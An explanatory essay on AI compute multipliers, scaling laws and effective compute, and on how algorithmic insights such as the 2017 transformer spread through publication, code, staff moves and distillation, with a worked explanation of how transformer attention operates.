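# How algorithmic ideas multiply computing power in AI, and how publication spreads them

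## What a compute multiplier is

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a new idea cuts the computing power needed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a given level of performance. If an old method takes a thousand chips running for a month and a better one takes five hundred for the same time, the better method has a multiplier of 2. The effect is much like owning twice as many chips.

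An algorithmic insight is a new idea about a model's architecture, training method or use of data that changes what a given amount of computing achieves. For most of the 2010s, researchers published such insights, and competitors could use them within months. The best-known example is the transformer, the network architecture underlying today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Since then, the leading companies have become secretive about their methods, while several Chinese developers have published theirs in detail.

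### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Developers set most of these numbers in pretraining. Software feeds the model a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

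The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 3 corresponds to guessing among about twenty equally likely tokens, since e³ is roughly 20.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning additions and multiplications of decimal numbers). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for transformers of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition as the text passes forward through the model, and the other four are in the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number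 of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over 80,000 times as much.

What does more compute buy? Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss followed a simple formula, a scaling law:

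L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a fitted constant, and the formula assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 after one tenfold rise and to 2.38 after a second. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The formula cannot hold forever, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a floor, L(C) = L∞ + AC^−α, and treats the law as a local fit to data, with slopes that differ between experimental settings.

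Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of Kaplan's co-authors, described the same pattern in terms of useful work rather than loss in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. As an illustration, he wrote that a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold rise in spending adds about the same amount.

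### Shifting the curve

The same essay uses the term "compute multiplier." A 2x multiplier halves the cost of reaching a given score, so a 40 percent score costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and a 60 percent score costs $50 million instead of $100 million. On a graph of performance against compute, the whole curve shifts to the left.

According to Amodei, every frontier company (one that trains models at or near the best current performance) regularly finds many compute multipliers. Most are small, around 1.2x, but some are around 2x, and occasionally one is around 10x. Thirteen multipliers of 1.2x, if they simply multiply, come to slightly more than 10x. Amodei gives no data for these sizes, so they rest on his experience running such a company.

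Measuring a multiplier means holding performance equal and comparing compute. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on a small change to the way transformers keep track of word order, shows how researchers do it. They train models of several sizes with the old method and with the new one, and draw a curve of loss against compute for the old method. Then they take a model trained the new way, read off how much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss, and divide:

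multiplier = C_old / C_new, where L_old(C_old) = L_new(C_new)

The result is a compute-equivalent gain, which is a measured compute multiplier, and the older method is the reference algorithm. A multiplier is meaningful only relative to a stated reference algorithm.

This measurement is delicate because loss falls slowly as compute grows. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 2x multiplier lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent, and a 1.2x multiplier lowers it by 0.9 percent. An error of 1 percent in the loss therefore becomes an error of about 22 percent in the multiplier, which is about the size of the most common multipliers' gains. *LeRoPE* also warns that straight lines drawn between widely spaced training runs overstate the multiplier. The real curve lies below such a line, so the old method appears to need more compute than it does.

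### Effective compute

A developer usually has more chips and better methods than it had two years ago. Effective compute combines both in one number by multiplying actual training compute by the accumulated multipliers, measured relative to a stated older method.

Suppose a company once trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. It now has five times as much compute, and has found one 2x multiplier and three 1.2x multipliers. Together they give 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 3.5. The company's effective compute is therefore 5 × 10²⁴ × 3.5, or roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It can train a model that would have taken about 17 times the original compute with the old methods.

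Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made this calculation for the field as a whole. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and image-recognition methods came to need 25 times less compute for a fixed accuracy. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This figure estimates how much more compute researchers would have needed to bring the models of 2012 up to the abilities of 2018 by scaling them up, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Hernandez and Brown called this part of their work speculative, and caution is justified because the 25x comes from image recognition, while the largest runs of the period included systems for playing games. They thought 25x was probably too low for those systems.

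Both examples assume simple multiplication, which doesn't always hold. If two ideas fix the same weakness, the second adds little once the first is in place. A multiplier may also be scale-dependent, meaning its size changes with the amount of compute. The usual picture of a curve sliding sideways assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, as Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from the research group Epoch AI. Experiments have found both overlapping ideas and scale-dependent multipliers. These exceptions are one reason estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly growth of accumulated multipliers, agree on little more than "several-fold".

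### Algorithms, hardware and new kinds of training

In his essay, Amodei distinguishes three dynamics in AI development: scaling up along the curve, shifting the curve, and shifting the paradigm by starting to scale something new. He counts new generations of chips as shifting the curve, because they also make a given score cheaper to reach. For the history of ideas, it is better to treat chips and algorithms separately.

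Pilz and colleagues divide the process of turning money into performance into two steps. Hardware converts dollars into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. A chip with twice the performance per dollar halves the price of each operation, while an algorithmic insight with a 2x multiplier halves the number of operations needed. Both halve the total cost, so a drop in cost alone doesn't show which one improved. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and improvements in both hardware and algorithms contributed to the drop.

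Larger budgets are also distinct from compute multipliers. Epoch AI (2026), in figures updated in November, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Better chips therefore account for only a modest part of the growth in compute, and the rest comes from using more chips and training for longer.

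Software that keeps chips busier, so that they spend less time waiting for data, falls between the two steps. It lowers the cost without changing the number of operations. Amodei counts it as a compute multiplier, but it doesn't change a measurement in FLOP, and Hernandez and Brown left such gains out. Such software can therefore have a large multiplier in dollars but none in the strict sense, which counts only operations.

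In 2024 several companies began adding a second stage of training after pretraining. In this stage, which uses reinforcement learning, a model works through problems step by step, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The stage has its own budget and its own scaling curve. Every company was still near the bottom of that curve in January 2025, so raising spending on the stage from $0.1 million to $1 million brought what Amodei called "huge gains". Those gains came from spending more on the second stage, not from finding a cheaper way to reach the same pretraining loss.

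Ho draws the line differently, counting the first reasoning models as software progress and citing an estimate that they brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. That figure is legitimate for those tests, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everything a model does.

### Where the savings go

A company with $100 million for a training run and a new 2x multiplier can either spend $50 million to train the model it had planned, or spend the full $100 million on a model that would otherwise have cost $200 million. Amodei claims that companies choose the better model because more capable systems are so valuable. In his account, they put all the savings into capability, limited only by the money they can raise, and total spending rises as training gets cheaper.

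The main evidence in Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while better algorithms were rapidly cutting the cost of a given result. This refutes the idea that efficiency must shrink spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise, since investors may have had other reasons to spend more.

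The pattern isn't guaranteed to last. The same essay notes that spending on computers grew to about 1 percent of GDP by 2000 and then declined as a share, even though computing kept getting cheaper. It also cautions against the popular appeal to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a fuel more efficiently can raise total consumption of it, because in modern energy markets the rebound is usually too weak to have that effect. Whether the pattern lasts depends on whether people keep finding new uses for better models. Once performance on a task reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for recognising handwritten digits, there is no further improvement to spend the savings on.

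Who gains from a compute multiplier depends on how widely it is shared. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which lets developers with smaller budgets reach a given performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer get better performance from the same budget. If all developers get the same insight, small ones reach last year's frontier while the biggest spenders move on to a new one. A company that keeps the insight to itself in effect has extra chips that its competitors lack.

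### Why an idea is not a chip

The comparison between a multiplier and extra chips holds within one company but fails across several. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it interferes with another's. A chip is rival because it cannot work on two companies' training runs at the same time. Ideas are nonrival. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel in economics, gives the example of the Pythagorean theorem, which any number of people can use without leaving less for others.

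Suppose ten developers own equal clusters of chips and one of them publishes a 2x multiplier that works for all ten. Their total effective compute doubles without anyone making more chips. Gains from ideas and chips multiply, so a developer that also doubles its chips has four times its original effective compute. This is a simple case of the increasing returns central to Romer's theory of economic growth.

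Ideas are also harder to control than hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that users can be kept away from hardware because it is physical, whereas restricting access to algorithms, data or trained models is much more difficult. Nobody can recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. Even an unpublished insight is hard to keep secret, because it exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one.

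However, copying an idea is easy only for someone who understands it. Large training runs are difficult engineering, and much of what makes them work is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out. A multiplier also acts only on the compute its user already has, so even a 10x insight may be worth little to a developer with very few chips.

### How an insight spreads

Diffusion is the spread of an insight from its originators to other developers who put it to use. An insight, or the advantage it brings, can reach a competitor in several ways:

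- Researchers describe a method in a paper, and others rebuild it from the description.
- Developers release code, which spares others the rebuilding and settles details that a paper may leave vague.
- A company releases a model's weights, its trained parameters, which hand over the finished result and can also reveal some of the methods behind it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe.
- Employees change jobs and take what they know with them, a channel that Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, traced among more than 16,000 American companies.
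- Another team has the same idea independently.
- A developer collects the outputs of a competitor's model and trains its own model on them, a technique called distillation.
- Someone steals the information, as when an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology.

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets between companies in their heads.

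Independent discovery is, strictly speaking, an alternative to diffusion. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* uses the word "diffusion" only when one party acquires what another already had, and treats multiple discovery as a separate phenomenon. The distinction matters a great deal for judging the effect of publication, because if three teams were about to find an idea anyway, the paper that announced it saved the other two only some months.

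Distillation passes on abilities more than methods. It can look like a large compute multiplier, but it requires a stronger model to copy, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a language model called BERT for 3 percent of the training compute. That saving was possible only because someone had already trained BERT.

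From outside, most of these routes look alike. A method appears at one company, and some months later a competitor's model uses it or performs as if it did. To understand the history of these ideas, we therefore need to know how large the multipliers are when measured carefully, and whether publication spread them or they would have spread anyway.

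## Open publication and the invention of the transformer, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won a public image-recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet, which made far fewer errors than earlier methods. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a study of the careers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, attributes the breakthrough to a combination of data, chips and algorithms. The ImageNet collection supplied millions of labelled pictures, and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, made it practical to train large networks on those pictures. In 2013 Google bought a startup that had grown out of Hinton's laboratory, and all three researchers joined Google.

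Many others followed them from universities into companies but kept publishing their results. The transformer came out of this arrangement, as Google researchers built it largely from parts that other people had published and then published it themselves.

### How ideas moved

In the 2010s, AI researchers usually posted new results first as preprints, papers that have not yet gone through review, on the free online archive arXiv. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, note that AI preprints often come out months or years before formal publication. Their data begin in 2021, but the practice is older. More than half of the 40 works cited in the expanded version of the transformer paper are listed as preprints. One of them, from May 2017, describes a translation system built by Facebook researchers. The transformer paper came out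 the following month and included that system's scores in its comparison table.

Formal publication was also fast, because AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review papers much more quickly than journals do. In *I, Google*, a study of corporate involvement in AI research, Yue (2023) notes that a conference paper may report a project that took only a few months, whereas findings in economics or management can take more than three years to appear.

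A preprint could spread an idea even without formal publication. Yue gives the example of distillation. Researchers at Cornell University developed an early form of it and published it in 2006. Hinton and colleagues at Google later extended it to neural networks, using the company's speech and image data. A conference rejected their 2015 paper and it appeared only as a preprint, but by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations.

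Public code made copying even easier. In *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the new architecture, Uszkoreit (2017) told readers they could download the Tensor2Tensor software library and train their own transformer with a few commands.

Researchers used shared benchmarks to judge which ideas were worth copying. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. ImageNet was the benchmark for pictures. For translation, many groups used data from a 2014 workshop known as WMT. The data included about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs for training and a separate set of sentences for testing. Since everyone translated the same test sentences, a team could compare its system with a competitor's using the score in the competitor's paper.

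### Why companies let their staff publish

Publishing a useful method gives it to competitors, so companies need a reason to do it. In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies of corporate publishing and found five kinds of incentive: accessing outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting a patent strategy, building a reputation and helping to sell products. Many of those studies concern drugs, biotechnology and chemicals, where patents protect products better than they protect an idea about neural networks. The list is a useful guide to AI, but evidence from AI itself is better where it exists.

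The best such evidence concerns recruitment. Scientists generally want to publish because their reputations and future jobs depend on it, and after 2012 the good ones could bargain. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed compared 200 million American job advertisements with 1.1 million publications and found that companies trying to hire AI staff published more AI papers, mostly in the fields where they were hiring. To test whether demand for staff caused the increase, Ahmed used differences in companies' exposure to AI, which affected that demand but should not have affected publications directly.

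Companies also used papers to help decide whom to hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Companies that hired this way got researchers who had already published and would probably want to continue.

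Learning from outsiders is harder to measure. A company that publishes can discuss its work with academics, who may then extend its methods or find faults in them. Rotolo and colleagues trace this argument to a 1995 article by the science-policy scholar Diana Hicks, who held that a company that publishes gains the credibility to take part in academic research and signals that it has unpublished knowledge to trade. In AI, universities and companies often shared researchers. Yue identified 3,965 people who had worked for both at the same time. One of them, Joelle Pineau, led research at Facebook while spending half her time on university research at McGill.

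Yue's data also suggest that outsiders benefited from the companies' research. Papers with corporate involvement at top AI conferences averaged 115 citations, against 38 for those without. Most of the difference came from companies employing strong researchers. But when Yue compared papers by the same person in the same year and adjusted for field, corporate involvement was still associated with 12 to 44 percent more citations. Companies had computing clusters and data that universities lacked, so some of their papers reported work that would have been hard to do elsewhere.

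The last reason usually given for publishing is that the companies' income did not depend on keeping their methods secret. Google and Facebook earned most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft from software and services. A competitor with an equally good translation system would not have taken away many of Google's advertisers. The studies that Rotolo and colleagues reviewed support the idea that companies publish more readily when they have other ways to profit from their research. How much this influenced any particular decision at Google or Facebook can only be inferred.

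Reputation mattered to investors as well as to scientists. IESE Insight, a business school's research magazine, lists attracting investors among the benefits of companies publishing papers. According to Advisor Perspectives (2023), technology companies commonly shared new techniques because they wanted feedback, talent and a community of supporters.

Companies were still less open than universities. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with others who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, and obtained several times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms removed about 1,000 AI papers a year from the public record. Ahmed found that companies tended to publish their less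 commercially valuable work. The open culture of the 2010s was therefore selective, and what companies published depended heavily on whether they could tell which ideas were valuable.

### The parts that others had published

In 2016 the standard network for translating text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning that it processes a text one token after another and carries a running summary forward. Researchers had spent years improving it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention is All you Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, removed the recurrence altogether and kept several other published components:

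- **Attention** came from Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who posted their paper in September 2014. Bahdanau was then at a university in Bremen, and the other two were in Montreal. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers before writing the translation. With attention, the network could draw on every source word again each time it produced a new one.
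- **Residual connections** came from Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun of Microsoft, in a conference paper of 2016 on image recognition. Each layer's input skips past the layer and joins its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. This makes networks with many layers much easier to train.
- **Layer normalisation** came from Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton in Toronto, in a preprint of July 2016. It rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range, which keeps training stable.
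- **The Adam optimiser** came from Diederik Kingma in Amsterdam and Ba in Toronto, at a conference in 2015. An optimiser is the rule that decides how far to adjust each parameter at each training step. Adam chooses a separate step size for every parameter from the recent history of its adjustments.

None of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper had written any of these four papers. The smaller parts had equally scattered origins. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its data, came from a 2014 paper by Hinton's group. Without it, the standard transformer lost 1.2 points of translation quality, a large difference.

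*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) uses the transformer paper to illustrate two ways of building on earlier work. Vaswani and colleagues discussed the LSTM and its many extensions at length because they were proposing a replacement for the LSTM. They mentioned layer normalisation only briefly and used it as a ready-made component, which they could do because it had been published in a form that worked outside its original setting.

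The team invented the transformer by bringing together several ideas and leaving out both recurrence and convolution, a technique that combines neighbouring positions. A note in the paper records what each member contributed. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the model represents each word using other words in the same text. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first versions. Noam Shazeer proposed the particular form of attention, the use of several attention "heads" and a way of representing word order. Niki Parmar, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez and Łukasz Kaiser tested variants and wrote much of the software. Self-attention had appeared in earlier papers, including one from 2016 that Uszkoreit co-wrote, but as far as the team knew, nobody had built a complete translation model that relied on it without recurrence or convolution.

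### How the transformer works

Software first splits the text into tokens. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns in training. In their standard model, this list had 512 entries. At this point a word has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

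Attention fixes this by mixing in information from the surrounding words. The model multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned tables (matrices), which gives three new lists:

- The query represents what kind of information would be useful for this token.
- The key represents what kind of information this token has to offer.
- The value is the information that other tokens receive from it.

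To update "bank", the model compares its query with the key of every token in the text, including its own. It compares two lists by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results, an operation called the dot product. A high score means a good match. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. In matrix form, for all tokens together:

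Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token. QKᵀ is the grid of scores for every pair of tokens, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax turns scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

This small example uses made-up numbers to show the arithmetic for "bank" in the phrase "the river bank". The query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1), which has four entries, so √d is 2. The keys and values are given below, and the two entries of each value stand for "to do with water" and "to do with money".

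| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (5, 5) |

For "river", the dot product is 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 6, and dividing by 2 gives 3. The three exponentials are e⁰ = 1, e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, which total about 23.8. The weight of "river" is therefore 20.1 / 23.8, or 0.844. The weighted average of the values is

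0.042 × (0, 0) + 0.844 × (10, 0) + 0.114 × (5, 5) ≈ (9.0, 0.6)

The value of "bank" alone was split evenly between water and money, but the result is almost entirely about water. In a real model, the entries rarely have such clear meanings, and training sets all the numbers.

Dividing by √d matters for training. Without it, the scores in the example would be 0, 6 and 2, and "river" would get a weight of 0.98. With longer lists, the scores spread out further. If the entries are random with a variance of 1, a dot product of 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 8. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to a single token, and small changes to the parameters have almost no effect on the output, so the model learns very slowly. Dividing by √64 reduces the standard deviation to 1.

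#### Heads, word order and feed-forward layers

One weighted average can express only one pattern of relevance, but a word usually relates to others in several ways. A pronoun, for example, relates to both its verb and the noun it stands for. The transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The standard model had eight heads. Each used queries, keys and values of 64 entries rather than 512, so all eight together took about as much computation as one full-sized head. The model joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. In translation tests, a single head scored 0.9 points lower than the best setting, and 32 heads did slightly worse than eight.

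Attention by itself takes no account of word order. If someone shuffled the tokens, each would still get the same weighted average, and "dog bites man" would be equivalent to "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of numbers to each embedding that depends on its position in the text:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position, and i runs through the pairs of entries in the embedding. The first entries change quickly from one position to the next, and the last ones change slowly, a little like the second hand and hour hand of a clock. The team also tried letting the model learn its own position numbers, which worked almost equally well. They kept the sine waves because these might work better on texts longer than any in the training data.

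After attention, each token passes through a feed-forward network, which processes it separately from the others:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The first matrix expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, the max function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix shrinks the list back to 512. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network transforms the information that has arrived at each token. The paper's title mentions only attention, but the feed-forward network's two matrices hold about 2.1 million parameters, twice as many as the attention matrices in the same encoder layer.

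Each of these steps has a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output, followed by layer normalisation. The result is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the input and Sublayer is either attention or the feed-forward network. In the original transformer, the encoder was a stack of six such layers that processed the source sentence. The decoder, also a stack of six, produced the translation, and each of its layers had an additional attention step that drew on the encoder's output. The decoder's final output was a probability for every possible next token.

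### Why it used chips better than an LSTM

An LSTM computes its summary of the first ten words from its summary of the first nine, so it must process a 50-word sentence in 50 sequential steps. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that can work at the same time, and a single step leaves many of them idle. Developers can use the idle units by processing many sentences together, but long sentences take up so much memory that only a few fit.

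In a transformer, the comparisons between words within a layer don't depend on each other, so the chip can do them all at once as a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of work GPUs do best. The layers still have to run in order, but there are six of them whether the sentence has 10 words or 100.

The decoder must learn to predict each word without seeing it. During training, the software feeds in the whole correct translation and, at each position, masks the later words by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The model can therefore practise predicting every word of a 50-word translation in a single pass. When it translates a new sentence, it still has to produce one word at a time, because each word depends on the ones before it.

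The transformer also makes it easier to learn connections between distant words. In an LSTM, information from the first word of a sentence must survive every step in between to influence the fiftieth, and the longer that path, the harder it is for the network to learn the connection. In a transformer, any two words connect directly within one layer. Uszkoreit illustrates this with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network would have to read every word between "bank" and "river" to determine what "bank" means, whereas the transformer can link the two in one step.

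The drawback of attention is that it compares every token with every other, so a text of n tokens needs n² comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples them. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that one attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and one recurrent layer nd², where d is now the length of a token's list of numbers. With d = 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 tokens, the same number for 512, and ten times as many for 5,120. These figures leave out the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, which also grow as nd², so the real saving on short sentences is smaller.

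The computation needed for attention grew with the square of the text's length, which hardly mattered for the sentences of a translation test but would have been a severe problem for whole books. The team suggested limiting each word's attention to nearby words, so that computation would grow only in proportion to length. Distant words would then need several steps to connect, which would remove part of the transformer's advantage.

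### What the 2017 experiments found

The researchers trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The "base" model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours to train, and the "big" model, with 213 million, took three and a half days. They tested both with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches human translations.

On English to German, the big model scored 28.4 and the base model 27.3. Both beat the previous best of 26.4, which came from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. On English to French, the conference version of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports 41.0 for the big model. The expanded version reports 41.8 in its summary and table, but still 41.0 in the text. Either figure beats every earlier single model, but only 41.8 beats the best earlier ensemble, which scored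 41.3.

The paper also estimated what each system had cost to train:

| System | English–German BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google, LSTM) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (Facebook, convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts (Google) | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
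| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English to German, the base transformer scored 2.7 points higher than Google's LSTM system with a seventh of the compute. It used about a third of the compute of Facebook's system and less than a twentieth of the compute of the best ensemble. On English to French, the base model used far less compute than anything else in the table but also scored lowest. For French, the claim of better quality with less compute therefore depends on the big model, which used about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single system.

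The ratio of 7 between the first and sixth rows is only a rough measure of the transformer's compute multiplier. The transformer also scored higher, so the ratio understates its advantage. Other features of the comparison may exaggerate it. Different teams built the systems at different times, with different settings and varying amounts of care, and the newest benefited from what had been learned since the earlier ones.

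The compute figures are also estimates based on chip time. The team multiplied the length of each training run by the number of GPUs and by a standard speed for that type of GPU, for example 9.5 trillion operations per second for a P100. For the big model this gives 302,400 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10¹², or 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The method assumes that every system kept a given type of chip equally busy, so it would overcount the operations of an LSTM that left its chips half idle. The ratios therefore combine two benefits, needing fewer operations and wasting less of the chip, and only the first is strictly a compute multiplier. Later experiments separated the two by training both architectures under the same conditions.

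In his announcement, Uszkoreit claimed that the transformer needed less computation and fit the hardware better, and that it trained up to ten times faster. Which of the two advantages saved the time hardly mattered to a company paying for chips by the hour.

### What the team foresaw

Vaswani and colleagues expected the transformer to be useful beyond translation and planned to apply it to images, audio and video. They also planned to reduce the computation that attention needs for long inputs and to make text generation less sequential. In the expanded version of their paper, they gave early evidence that the design was general by testing it on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. With little adjustment, a four-layer transformer trained with extra data scored 92.7 out of 100, close to the 93.3 of the best specialised system.

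"Attention Is All You Need" also reported that bigger models did better, as expected. But it compared only a handful of sizes, up to 213 million parameters, and fitted no scaling law. Training GPT-4 later took over 400,000 times as much compute as training the paper's big model. None of the paper's experiments trained a transformer simply to continue ordinary text, which is how developers pretrain today's language models. Nothing in the paper suggests that such training might produce a system able to answer questions or write programs.

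Google made little effort to keep the method secret. In the announcement, Uszkoreit described sentences in which "it" could refer to an animal or a street, two nouns with different genders in French. The transformer translated them correctly, but the version of Google Translate then in service did not. Google was publishing a method, with code, that outperformed its own product on a known weakness. Uszkoreit added that the team looked forward to seeing "what the community can do with the Transformer."

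Google's decision to publish the transformer is hard to reconcile with Ahmed's finding that companies publish their less valuable papers, unless Google misjudged its value. The company's later conduct suggests that it did. According to Advisor Perspectives, Google left the transformer largely unused for years. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate sentences, and Google, which earned its money from advertising, had little reason to keep it secret.

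## How the transformer spread after 2017

Google's researchers posted the transformer paper on 12 June 2017. On 11 June 2018 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, announced a language model built on the same design. Four months later, Google announced a better model that drew on OpenAI's. By 2021 researchers were using transformers, or closely related designs, for pictures and proteins as well as text. Because each group published its work, readers can see what it took from the others.

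| Model | First public | Months after the preprint | Developer | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 12 | OpenAI | Decoder only, pretrained on books |
| BERT | October 2018 | 16 | Google | Encoder only, using context on both sides |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 20 | OpenAI | GPT's design, about 13 times larger |
| Vision Transformer | October 2020 | 40 | Google | Pieces of a picture instead of words |
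| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | 41 | DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company | Attention over tables of related proteins |

### OpenAI's GPT

The Google team had trained its translation models on pairs of sentences, so it could use only text that somebody had translated. OpenAI trained on plain text. Its announcement of 11 June 2018, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*, calls the method "a combination of two existing ideas". These were the transformer and pretraining a model on plain text before fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google had pretrained and fine-tuned LSTMs in 2015, and Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder did the same in early 2018.

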